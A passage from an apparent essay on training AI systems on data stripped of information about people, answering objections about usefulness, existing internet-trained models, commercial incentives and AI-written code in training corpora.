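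A computer can check some programming tasks, such as sorting a list, without any information about people, but whether a booking page is easy to use depends on its users. The textbook objection therefore rules out a corpus with no trace of people, but it doesn't show that reducing the traces is useless. Reducing them makes the most sense for a system that will do tasks like sorting, and the least for one that will build whatever software customers order.

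### Is the proposal out of date?

Another objection is that developers already train leading language models on much of the internet, which contains far more information about people than any collection of error messages. Developers would have to change their methods dramatically to build an AI scientist confined to formal problems.

For those models, the objection is correct. Removing strings from code achieves nothing if the same model is also trained on novels and forum arguments. But developers can train a new model from scratch on whatever they choose. The researchers who filtered out text about biological threats trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models this way. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they removed only one subject, and knowledge of people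 is useful in many more tasks than knowledge of dangerous organisms.

Companies may also have little reason to train such a model. A reader of the Garrabrant and Shah transcript asked why companies would use these methods instead of whatever produced the best results fastest and most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant would say that any plan would involve some hard step.

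The success of general models has also created a newer problem for anyone collecting code. A corpus gathered today includes AI-written code, with messages, test names and sample customers invented by models trained on internet text. A model trained on that corpus would learn about people indirectly, from models that had already learned a great deal about them. A developer could avoid this by using only code from before AI coding tools became common, but the model would then learn nothing about newer programming languages and libraries.
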